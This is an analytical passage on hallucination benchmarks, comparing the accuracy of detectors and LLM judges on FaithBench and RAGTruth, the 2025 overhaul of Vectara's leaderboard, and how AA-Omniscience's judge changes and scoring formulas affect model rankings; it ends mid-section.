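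Bao and colleagues report each detector's *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries it catches and the share of sound summaries it passes. Random guessing scores 50%. In the notation of the judge-error formula, balanced accuracy is (s + 1 − f)/2, so s − f = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. The table lists these scores, with unwanted and questionable summaries counted as hallucinated. For judges, it uses the better of two prompts.

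| Detector or judge | Balanced accuracy | s − f |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS (splits the summary into claims, uses GPT-4o) | 62.3% | 0.25 |
| o1-mini as judge | 61.2% | 0.22 |
| TruLens (splits the summary, uses GPT-4o) | 61.1% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini as judge | 58.9% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 56.2% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4-Turbo as judge | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| HHEM-2.1 (commercial) | 55.3% | 0.11 |
| MiniCheck (three versions) | 50.1% to 55.2% | 0.00 to 0.10 |
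| TrueTeacher | 52.9% | 0.06 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.0% | 0.04 |
| AlignScore (two sizes) | 51.3% to 52.0% | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| True-NLI | 51.0% | 0.02 |
| HHEM-1 | 48.7% | −0.03 |

With an s − f of 0.04, HHEM-2.1-Open would shrink a true ten-point gap between two models to 0.4 points. Most detectors erred by being too lenient. The researchers broke down the errors of 13 detectors, and for nine of them, more than 70% of the errors were unwanted hallucinations that the detector passed as consistent.

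### What choosing hard cases does to the figures

These accuracies are low partly because of how the researchers chose the summaries. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, either two or three of them are right. On a set of only such splits, their average accuracy must lie between 40% and 60%, however good they are on other summaries. FaithBench could include up to three undisputed summaries per passage, so its selection method lowers accuracy less than in this example, but still lowers it.

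*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* shows the difference by running the same detectors on three other human-labelled datasets. Its FaithBench figures are slightly higher than the originals because it leaves out benign and questionable summaries. Both judges in this table used the same prompt.

| Balanced accuracy | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench |
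|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini-high as judge | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o helped select the FaithBench passages, which puts them at a disadvantage on that benchmark. Bespoke-MiniCheck was not used in the selection but still scored 23 to 24 points lower on FaithBench than on the other datasets, so the disputed summaries are hard for detectors in general. The order of the detectors also changes. Bespoke-MiniCheck is three points ahead of o3-mini-high on the meetings but almost eight behind on FaithBench.

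The 52% figure doesn't measure HHEM's accuracy on a whole leaderboard, where many summaries are easy to judge. But when two leading models both do well on the easy summaries, their relative ranking depends on the hard ones.

### The human order and Vectara's order

Bao and colleagues also ranked the ten models by the human labels and printed Vectara's leaderboard order next to the result.

| Model | Unwanted only | Any hallucination label | Order on Vectara's leaderboard |
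|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1st) | 66.7% (2nd) | 1st |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% (2nd) | 61.3% (1st) | 2nd |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% (3rd) | 68.0% (3rd) | 3rd |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% (6th) | 69.3% (4th) | 4th |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% (5th) | 77.3% (5th) | 5th |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3rd) | 82.7% (7th) | 6th |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.3% (10th) | 85.3% (9th) | 7th |
| Phi-3 mini | 65.3% (7th) | 80.0% (6th) | 8th |
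| Command-R | 68.0% (8th) | 92.0% (10th) | 9th |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3% (9th) | 84.0% (8th) | 10th |

Vectara's order reverses six of the 45 model pairs in the unwanted column (τ = 0.71) and five in the column for any label (τ = 0.78). This agreement is closer than HHEM's accuracy on these summaries would suggest, probably because the leaderboard also includes many easier articles on which the same models tend to do well.

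The rankings in the two human columns agree less with each other (τ = 0.67) than either does with Vectara's. Changing whether true but unsupported additions count as hallucinations therefore altered the ranking at least as much as replacing people with a detector. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was affected most, dropping from joint third to seventh because a benign hallucination was the worst fault in 21% of its summaries. With 75 summaries per model, the four-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the human labels separate the top of the table from the bottom but not neighbouring models.

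### FaithJudge: giving the judge human-labelled examples

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* also introduces FaithJudge, which puts human labels into the judge's prompt. Before assessing a FaithBench summary, the judge reads the other nine summaries of the same article with the annotators' notes. Each note gives the words marked, the related part of the article, and the label chosen. Models often make errors at the same point in an article, so the notes probably show the judge where to look.

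FaithJudge, with o3-mini-high as the judge, reached 84.0% balanced accuracy on FaithBench. The same model reached 68.8% with the best ordinary prompt, so the labelled examples account for most or all of the 15-point gain. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.6% on whole summaries and 66.7% when another model first split each summary into claims. FaithJudge caught 81% of the unwanted hallucinations and flagged 13% of the consistent summaries, which gives an s − f of 0.68. A true ten-point gap would appear as 6.8 points with FaithJudge, 3.8 with the ordinary prompt and 0.5 with HHEM on whole summaries.

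The gain was smaller on RAGTruth, which is easier, at about four to five points for summaries and question answering and ten for descriptions of businesses written from structured data. FaithJudge works only for articles whose summaries people have already labelled, so it can grade a new model's summaries of those articles but not summaries of new articles. It also flagged too few summaries from Command-R, Mistral and Qwen, the three models with the most unwanted hallucinations, so they look closer to the leaders than they are.

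Compared with the human order for any hallucination label, FaithJudge reversed 6 of the 45 pairs of models (τ = 0.73) and Vectara's HHEM leaderboard reversed 16 (τ = 0.29). The two automatic orders disagree on every pair that only one of them reversed, so a buyer who switched from one to the other would see at least 10 pairs (more than a fifth) and at most 22 change places. The τ between the two is therefore between 0.02 and 0.56.

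The 16 reversals conflict with the five in FaithBench's own table, which uses the same ten models and the same broad definition. Part of the difference may come from the human labels. The later paper used the worst label that a majority of annotators supported instead of the worst from any annotator, which reduced the number of summaries with a hallucination label from 575 to 547. Vectara also updates its leaderboard continually, so the order of its models may have changed. There is strong evidence that FaithJudge labels individual summaries better than HHEM, but how much better it ranks models is uncertain.

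### Six kinds of metric and 37 models

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. They had 37 models from five families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, answer TruthfulQA's questions and write replies for FaithDial, a dialogue dataset. They also used five decoding methods, the rules by which a model picks each next word. Two favour the most likely words, and three pick partly at random. To compare the metrics with human labels, they used existing labelled responses from Begin, another dialogue dataset, and from the dialogue and question-answering parts of the HaluEval dataset.

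Some of the metrics count words shared with a reference text, and others compare meanings numerically. Q² generates questions about the response and checks whether the source gives the same answers. Critic is a detector trained on dialogue, UniEval is a trained evaluator of consistency, and GPT-4 served as a judge. The researchers also combined five of the scores into an ensemble.

Most metrics correlated weakly or not at all. On Begin, UniEval's consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with GPT-4's verdicts. Agreement with people varied by dataset. Critic beat GPT-4 on one part of Begin (0.83 to 0.77, on a scale where chance is 0.50 to 0.56), but scored 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogues, where GPT-4 scored 0.74. GPT-4 had the best average at 0.74, followed by the ensemble at 0.72, though the ensemble's score is on a slightly different scale.

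Some of the agreement was misleading, which is the "mirage" in the paper's title. On two parts of Begin, UniEval and a meaning-based metric gave the same correct verdict more than 80% of the time because both labelled every response a hallucination, and most of the responses were. A metric that flags everything has an s − f of zero, so it is useless for ranking models.

The metrics gave conflicting results on whether larger models hallucinate less. Some scores improved with size, some worsened and many had no clear trend. Kulkarni and colleagues report that only GPT-4, used as a metric, consistently showed an improvement. Their significance tests are less clear-cut. Scores on five of the nine metrics tested, including GPT-4, differed significantly between size groups on both TruthfulQA and FaithDial, but such a test does not show the direction of the difference. One way the metrics can conflict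 is in how they score refusals. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their score on a metric that compares the response with a reference but raised it with GPT-4 and Critic.

The metrics agreed more on other comparisons. Nearly all showed a significant effect of decoding method, with fewer hallucinations when models favoured the most likely words. Most also showed an improvement in models trained to follow instructions. Larger differences between systems may persist across metrics when smaller ones do not, although the study covers dialogue and question answering and provides little direct evidence about summaries.

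### Have newer judges closed the gap?

The models in these studies are old by late-2026 standards. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 900 answers to short questions. Two people independently labelled 300 of the answers, and their agreement had a Cohen's κ of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Every automatic method agreed substantially less with the human labels.

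A common error was to flag a correct answer because it included true details missing from the short reference answer. This error can change a ranking, because judges have more to flag when a model includes more detail. Telling the judges to check for false statements instead of unsupported ones helped in most cases. The size of the problem varied among the newest judges, so using a more capable judge did not necessarily avoid it.

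In October 2026, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with five *decision models*, which choose one of a fixed set of verdicts and give a probability for each instead of writing text. Their test of faithfulness used 2,675 RAGTruth responses, of which people had marked 35% as hallucinated. Three judges were almost exactly tied:

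| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinated responses missed | Sound responses flagged | Share of all responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx (decision model) | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | 26% |
| jev (decision model) | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 37% |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the error rates, and it shows that balanced accuracy is a poor guide to the hallucination rate a judge will report. If these error rates held elsewhere, a model that hallucinated in 5% of its responses would have a measured rate of 6.5% with pplx and 32% with gpt-6-sol. All three judges have an s − f of 0.65, so they would still rank models in the same order if their error rates were the same for every model they assessed. The order could change if a judge's error rates varied between models, which is a bigger risk with gpt-6-sol. If it flagged 25% of one model's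 sound responses and 33% of another's, two models that both hallucinate 5% of the time would have measured rates nearly eight points apart.

This result is also relevant to the dental coaching study, in which GPT-6.1 Sol, a closely related model, raised many flags that no other judge supported. Some of those flags were probably false alarms, although the task and model version were different.

The best judge changed with the type of error. The decision model gpt-6-luna was best at finding fabricated facts, with 82.7%, but scored 64.0% on faithfulness. gpt-6-sol led by four to eight points at finding contradictions within a response and failures to follow instructions. On faithfulness, gpt-6-sol scored no higher than the 85% GPT-4o reached on RAGTruth's summaries in 2025, though the newer test also includes question answering and descriptions of businesses.

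The main drawback of gpt-6-sol for this task was its price, $10.97 for the 2,675 responses, compared with nine cents for pplx. Sending another decision model the responses pplx was least confident about raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, about two points above gpt-6-sol. Confidence was a less useful warning for gpt-6-sol. Across all five types, gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence on 69% of its errors.

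All these accuracies assume that the human labels are correct. The FaithJudge team found mistakes in FaithBench's annotations, and *Averaging Bias* (2026) examines summaries that people labelled faithful even though all five language-model judges flagged at least one sentence. In its sentence-by-sentence check of 25 summaries from the DiverSumm dataset, a human annotator found that 72% contained both faithful and unfaithful sentences, which a single label for the whole summary conceals. Some of gpt-6-sol's false alarms may therefore be hallucinations that the RAGTruth annotators missed. If so, its true false-alarm rate is below 28.8%, and pplx's true miss rate is above 31.5%.

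## Vectara's leaderboard before and after its documents changed

In November 2025, Vectara replaced the documents behind its Hallucination Leaderboard. Models still had to summarize a passage using only the information in it. Most models' hallucination rates rose, and OpenAI's GPT-5 went from having one of the lowest rates to one of the highest. The prompt, the detector and the treatment of refusals also changed, so they could also have contributed to these shifts.

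### The two sets of documents

The August 2025 edition of Vectara's *hallucination-leaderboard* used 1,000 short documents, mostly from a collection of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. Half of them were shorter than about 217 words and a quarter were shorter than 42, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. In that edition, 27 models, including one of Vectara's own, had hallucination rates of 2.0% or lower. The rates came from 831 of the documents, so the gap between a model at 1% and one at 2% had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, which was too large to separate the leading models. Vectara gave this clustering of low rates as a reason for replacing the documents.

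The new set has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens from ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. Vectara classed 3,792 as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. Its example of a simple text is a first-person article about panic attacks, and its example of a complex one is a page from a technical manual explaining how the settings of a device's input pins determine how it starts up. Five of the pins set the order in which the device tries its boot modes, while others control the width of a data connection, so a summary can easily assign a function to the wrong pin.

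When the new board opened, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led with a hallucination rate of 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were close behind. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. The board has continued to grow, and DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's profile of the project, lists more than 100 models and an update in May 2026. Vectara had published the old documents along with the models' summaries, but it keeps the new articles private so that developers can't tune their models to them.

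### The prompt, the detector and the refusals

The old prompt told the model to stick to the passage and asked for "a concise summary" of its core information. The new one adds "Do not infer", forbids the use of internal knowledge, and limits the summary to 20% of the original's length. For a document of the old median length, that would be 43 words, while GPT-5's summaries on the old board averaged 96. For a 5,000-word article the limit is 1,000 words, so models can now write far more than they did for a short news story.

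Vectara also changed the detector. It scored the August 2025 board with HHEM-2.1, its commercial detector at the time, though *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* names the weaker open version. DEV.co and Vectara's undated comparison of the two detectors both list HHEM-2.3 as the detector for the new board. Vectara may have adopted HHEM-2.3 shortly before the new documents or together with them, but the August rates and the new ones come from different versions. If HHEM-2.3 catches more hallucinations than its predecessor, it would have raised the rates even on the old documents.

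Vectara also changed which summaries count toward a model's hallucination rate. On the old board, it calculated every model's rate from the 831 documents that all the models had summarized, so no model could improve its rate by refusing hard documents. On the new board, it calculates each model's rate from the articles that model summarized and publishes the answer rate, the share of articles summarized, next to it. If a model refuses 5% of the articles, would have hallucinated in half of those, and hallucinates in 10% of the rest, its published rate is 10%, but its rate on the full set would have been 12%.

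The definition of a refusal must also have changed, because the old rule counted replies of five words or fewer as refusals, while the new prompt tells a model to answer with a seven-word sentence if it can't summarize a text.

### Ten models on both boards

A software vendor's compilation gives old and new hallucination rates for ten models. The old rates for eight of them match Vectara's August 2025 board. The other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out too late to be on that board. Vectara's launch announcement confirms that the new rates for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were above 10%, but the exact new figures come from the compilation.

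| Model | Old documents | New documents |
|---|---|---|
| Finix-S1-32B (Ant Group) | 0.6% (1st) | 1.8% (1st) |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (2nd) | 15.1% (10th) |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% (3rd) | 5.6% (2nd) |
| Grok-3 | 2.1% (4th) | 5.8% (3rd) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% (5th) | 6.1% (4th) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.2% (6th) | 11.8% (8th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% (7th) | 9.8% (6th) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.6% (8th) | 8.2% (5th) |
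| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5% (9th) | 12.0% (9th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (10th) | 11.3% (7th) |

Thirteen of the 45 pairs of models change places, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.42. Most of this instability comes from GPT-5, which is in eight of those pairs. Without it, five of the remaining 36 pairs change places and τ rises to 0.72.

Sampling error could explain the other five reversals, because in each pair the gap on one of the boards is within the margin of error. Three of the reversals are among Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, which were within 0.4 points of each other on the old board, where the margin is about two points. The other two are between DeepSeek-R1 and two Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. R1 was far behind both on the old board, but it leads them by only 0.5 and 0.7 points on the new one, where the margin is about one point.

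GPT-5's fall is too large for this explanation. It was clearly ahead of six other models on the old documents and is clearly behind all six on the new ones. Only its old leads over GPT-4.1 (0.6 points) and Grok-3 (0.7 points) were within the margin of error.

A uniformly stricter detector could not have produced these changes either, because GPT-5's hallucination rate rose almost elevenfold and GPT-4.1's nearly threefold, while R1's fell.

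### Which build of each model?

The comparison also assumes that each name refers to the same build on both boards. Vectara's August board listed several builds separately, and their rates on the same documents differed widely:

| Model | Builds and their rates on the old documents |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | high effort 1.4%, minimal effort 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | original 3.9%, March 2025 version 8.0% |
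| DeepSeek-R1 | original 14.3%, May 2025 version 7.7% |

"Effort" here means reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The old rates in the compilation belong to the first build in each row, but the names given with the new rates do not identify a build. If the new GPT-5 figure came from the minimal setting, it should be compared with the old 4.9%. The number of reversed pairs would then drop from 13 to seven, and τ would rise to 0.69. If the new DeepSeek-V3 figure came from the March version, there would be 17 reversals and τ would fall to 0.24. If the new R1 figure came from a different build, τ would not change, but R1 would have worsened from 7.7% to 11.3% rather than improved from 14.3%.

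The main result does not depend on the compilation. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a hallucination rate of 2.9% on the August board, where 43 models had lower rates, and it led the new board at launch three months later with 3.3%. It had fewer competitors there, because Vectara had left out older models that it thought few people still used. But GPT-5 at high effort and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b were both ahead of Flash-Lite in August, at 1.4% and 2.4%, and Vectara reports rates above 10% for both on the new articles.

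### Longer and harder articles

Vectara's breakdown of the new results is the best evidence that the documents themselves raised the hallucination rates, because the prompt and the detector were the same for all articles. The models it compared consistently hallucinated more on high-complexity articles than on low-complexity ones. When Vectara sorted the articles by length into ten groups, the rates generally rose with length.

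Part of the rise with length could come from the detector. In Vectara's test on council meeting transcripts, HHEM-2.3 caught 58.6% of the hallucinated summaries when the transcript was shorter than 4,608 characters and 73.2% when it was longer. Its balanced accuracy implies false-alarm rates of 2.8% on the shorter transcripts and 1.2% on the longer ones. With these error rates, a model that actually hallucinated in 10% of its summaries would have a measured rate of 8.3% on the short transcripts and 8.4% on the long ones, so the detector would hardly affect the comparison. However, 4,608 characters is only about 800 words, while the longest articles on the new board have about 24,000 words, and the detector's error rates could be different at that length.

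Summary length is another possible cause. The leaderboard scores each summary as a whole, as either hallucinated or sound, so a longer summary has more chances to fail. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of getting any given claim wrong, independently of the other claims. If one writes five claims per summary and the other writes 15, their hallucination rates would be 4.9% and 14.0%.

On the old board, summary length explained little of the difference between models. Of the eight compared models that were already on the August board, GPT-4.1 and the original R1 wrote the shortest summaries, averaging 72 and 77 words, but their hallucination rates were 2.0% and 14.3%. The May version of R1 wrote summaries 80% longer than the original's and had about half its hallucination rate. Length could matter more on the new articles, where the 20% limit leaves much more room for summaries to differ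 in length. A rate per claim, or a comparison of summaries of similar length, would test this.

Refusals are unlikely to explain GPT-5's fall. Leaving out refused articles helps models that refuse the hard ones, but GPT-5's competitors would have to refuse many articles to open gaps this wide. Refusals could easily affect the order of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are within 0.7 points of each other. Vectara's chart of the top 25 includes only models that summarized at least 95% of the articles, but as the earlier example showed, even a 5% refusal rate can improve a model's score by two points.

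### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Vectara noticed that the models with high hallucination rates included many *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Besides Gemini 3 Pro, at 13.6%, it named GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1 as "thinking models" with rates above 10%. One explanation is that these models draw conclusions from the passage and include them in the summary, where the detector flags them as unsupported.

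The closest test of this idea, from early 2025, compared only two models on the old leaderboard. DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model, on top of V3, yet R1's hallucination rate was 14.3% and V3's was 3.9%. Bao, Xu and Mendelevitch found in *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* that R1 hallucinated more with both HHEM and Google's FACTS method, so the difference did not depend on Vectara's detector.

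Xu and Mendelevitch, from the same team, then concluded in *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* that reasoning was probably not the main cause. R1 tended to "overhelp" by adding correct facts that were missing from the source. Mendelevitch told Semafor that the problem came from fine-tuning, the further training of a model after it is built. Semafor also reported that the reasoning models with the fewest hallucinations in Vectara's tests were closed ones from OpenAI and Google, which would be surprising if reasoning alone caused the problem.

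The August board allows a cleaner comparison because it includes some models with different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5's rate was 1.4% at high effort and 4.9% at minimal effort, a difference well outside the margin of error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same with thinking (4.5%) as without it (4.4%). OpenAI's o4-mini's rate was 6.8% at low effort and 5.1% at high effort, a difference within the margin. On short news documents, more reasoning did not make the same model hallucinate more, and it seems to have helped GPT-5.

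Long technical articles might have the opposite effect, since they give a model more to infer from. The high rates that Vectara reported at launch don't settle the question, because the models also differ in training, size and style. Some of them may not have been reasoning. The August board listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode as a separate entry, so a listing for plain "Claude Sonnet 4.5" could mean that the mode was off. The new prompt also forbids inference, so if reasoning models are adding inferences anyway, they are failing to follow an instruction as well as departing from the source.

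The most useful experiment would be to run GPT-5 at minimal and high effort on the new articles, with the same prompt and detector, and have people read a sample of the flagged summaries. If high effort produced more flags and most of them were for inferences, the explanation would be right for that model. Scoring both settings on the old documents with the new prompt and detector would then show how much of the change came from the documents.

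### When the added information is true

The leaderboard penalizes some harmless additions, such as calling a company German when the passage says only that it is based in Munich. Most people who worry about hallucination are thinking of invented court cases or wrong drug doses, so a rate that counts harmless additions in the same way can make a helpful model look dangerous. Xu and Mendelevitch themselves describe many of R1's hallucinations as benign, which gives this objection some support.

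Vectara answers part of the objection in its published reasons for its method. It argues that there is no general way to check a model's answer to an arbitrary question, because nobody outside the company that built the model knows exactly what data it learned from, but a tester can always compare a summary with its source. Vectara also points to *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a set of documents and passes the results to a model to write the answer. Businesses use this technique so that answers come from their own documents. A fact that the model adds from its training has no supporting document, and it may be out of date, or true in general but wrong for that company.

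This is a good reason to measure unsupported additions, but not to treat them all as equally serious. HHEM is given only the passage and the summary, so it can't reliably separate true additions from false ones. Separating them can change a model's rank, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in FaithBench. GPT-5's 15.1% could consist mostly of sensible inferences or mostly of errors. A law firm that needs to trace every sentence to a contract has reason to avoid the model in either case, but someone who wants the gist of a news article only needs to worry about the errors.

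## AA-Omniscience after a new judge and new questions

Vectara changed its documents, prompt and detector at around the same time, so it is hard to tell which change moved GPT-5. The effects of changes are easier to separate in AA-Omniscience, a factuality benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, because the firm replaced the judge in August 2026 and the questions in October, and kept the August judge for the new questions.

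### Short questions and four labels

The original test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated agent wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many right answers, to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020.

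Each question asks for a short, exact answer such as a name, a date or a number. Models get no documents or web search. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

A judge compares each response with a reference answer and gives it one of four labels. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8.

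| Response | Label |
|---|---|
| "24.8" | Correct |
| "25" | Partially correct |
| "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Incorrect |
| The model says it isn't certain without checking a source | Not attempted |

The partially correct label is for answers that are accurate but lack the detail the question asked for. It affects the hallucination rate because a judge that marked such an answer, like "25", as incorrect would count it as a hallucination.

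### One set of labels, several rates

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted responses. Artificial Analysis publishes three figures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and the firm now calls it the net score. A model scores above zero if it gives more correct answers than incorrect ones. In the first results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score at 4.8.

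The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Because it excludes correct answers, it mostly reflects willingness to guess and is not the share of a model's answers that are false. Artificial Analysis has also counted hallucinations as a share of all questions. Its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. By that count, Claude 4.1 Opus hallucinated on 31% of questions, while its rate by the published formula was about 49%.

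On the current board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a model's index is its accuracy minus the percentage of all questions it answers wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum reasoning effort has an accuracy of 68.4% and an index of 46.3, so it answers 68.4 − 46.3 = 22.1% of all questions wrong. Command A+ has an accuracy of 9.8% and an index of −2.7, so it answers 12.5% wrong. For Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, the accuracy in the table is calculated from its index of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11.4%.

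| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of non-correct responses (the published rate) | Wrong, of questions answered right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Command A+ | 9.8% | 12.5% | 14% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4% | 22.1% | 70% | 24% |

Fable 5.1's published hallucination rate is five times that of Command A+, which gets its low rate by declining most of the questions. When Command A+ gives an answer that is clearly right or wrong, it is wrong more than half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for Fable 5.1. The last column reverses the order of the two models. Carbon comes first in all three columns because it answers many questions correctly and usually declines the rest.

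The same problem already existed in 2025. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 at high effort had 81%, but among answers that were either right or wrong, 58% of Haiku's and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong.

In September 2026, before the questions changed, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have had a rate of 0%.

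### How much should a wrong answer cost?

The index avoids part of this problem by giving credit for correct answers. A right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, so a model with probability q of being right gains q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average by answering. This is positive when q is above 50%. If a wrong answer lost k points instead, the model should answer only when q is above k/(1 + k), which is 75% for k = 3.

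The choice of k, the penalty for a wrong answer when a right one adds one point, can change the order of the models. Fable 5.1 scores 68.4 − 22.1k and Command A+ scores 9.8 − 12.5k, so Command A+ overtakes only when k is above about six. Carbon overtakes Fable 5.1 when k is a little over 0.5. A student using a model to revise for a quiz might accept a k below that. A pharmacist checking a dose might want a k well above six, which would make Command A+ preferable to Fable 5.1, though a model that declined every question would score higher than both.

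Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their own setting rewards abstaining to some extent. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested. They considered this a rare case, since the model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions. Command A+ now gives a clearly right or wrong answer to only 22% of the questions, and its index is below 0.

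Artificial Analysis combines accuracy and hallucination rate in another way in its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Together, these two parts give Carbon about 10.3 points, Fable 5.1 about 8.3 and Command A+ about 5.3. A model that always abstained would get 5.0.

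### Three judges in a year

Jackson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Google then deprecated that model, and in the first half of 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On August 6, 2026, it replaced that judge with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

In its notice of the August change, Artificial Analysis (2026) called the effect on scores small. Most models moved by less than a point on the Intelligence Index, and the same models stayed at the top, with Claude Opus 5 first at 63. But a vendor's compilation of the firm's results shows Claude Opus 5's hallucination rate rising by 10.7 points that day.

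A 10.7-point rise in Opus 5's hallucination rate could leave no visible drop in its composite score. In August, the hallucination rate made up 4% of the composite, so the rise would lower the score by 0.107 × 4, or about 0.4 points. The notice also covered new judges for two other tests and a new version of a third, and gains on those could have offset the loss.

The new judge also changed fewer labels than the 10.7-point rise suggests. Opus 5 had an accuracy of about 61%, so about 39% of its 6,000 responses, or 2,340, were not fully correct. A rise of 10.7 points on that total is about 250 responses, or roughly 4% of all the questions. This assumes that the new judge only moved responses from "partially correct" or "not attempted" to "incorrect". If it also moved some from "correct" to "incorrect", it would have had to change more labels to produce the same rise, because each of those responses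 increases the number that were not fully correct as well as the number that were incorrect.

A 4% change is still notable, because judges usually have little room to disagree about short answers. The partially correct label may explain the disagreement here, since judges must decide how much missing detail is acceptable. One judge could reasonably accept "25" as a rough version of 24.8, and another could reject it because the question required a decimal place.

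### Why accurate models move more

The published rate magnifies any change in the labels, especially for accurate models. If a judge moves 1% of all responses from "partially correct" to "incorrect", the rate rises by 1 percentage point divided by the share of non-correct responses. The increase is 1.1 points for Command A+, 2.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 3.2 for Fable 5.1.

A judge with the same error rates on every model can't change how models rank on a rate calculated over all questions, but it can change how they rank on a rate that leaves correct answers out of the total. An example is a judge that wrongly marks 5% of every model's correct answers as incorrect and makes no other mistakes.

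| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 10% |
| Truly wrong, of all questions | 12% | 40.5% |
| True hallucination rate | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Judge's count of wrong answers, of all questions | 15.5% | 41.0% |
| Measured hallucination rate | 46.3% | 45.3% |

Model A has far more correct answers for the judge to mislabel and fewer non-correct responses, so the mislabeled answers affect its published rate more. It falls behind model B on that rate even though the judge treated both models identically. Their order by share of all questions stays the same.

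For this reason, the models that moved in August are not good evidence that the new judge is biased. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, replaced a Google judge, and the large increase in the compilation belongs to Anthropic's Opus 5, but harshness toward a competitor is only one possible explanation. Opus 5 was also among the most accurate models, which would have magnified the effect of any general increase in strictness. It may also give more answers of the "25" kind. Or the new judge may be right about those 250 responses, in which case the old rate was too low.

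Human labels would settle the matter, and Artificial Analysis has used some. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with manual grading better than GPT-5 and two open models did. According to the August notice, GPT-5.6 Luna was also chosen for its strong agreement with human judgment. Neither source gives an agreement rate. The methodology page describes the human validation of GPT-5.6 Luna only for two other tests, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. On both, the judge only has to decide whether an answer is correct. A judge could do that very well and still be too strict or too lenient about partial answers, and the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is most sensitive to how those are graded.

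A useful check would be for people to relabel responses whose label changed in August, drawn from several developers' models, without knowing the model or judge. A few hundred responses would probably show whether the new judge is stricter or more accurate, and whether that varies by developer.

### Half as many questions

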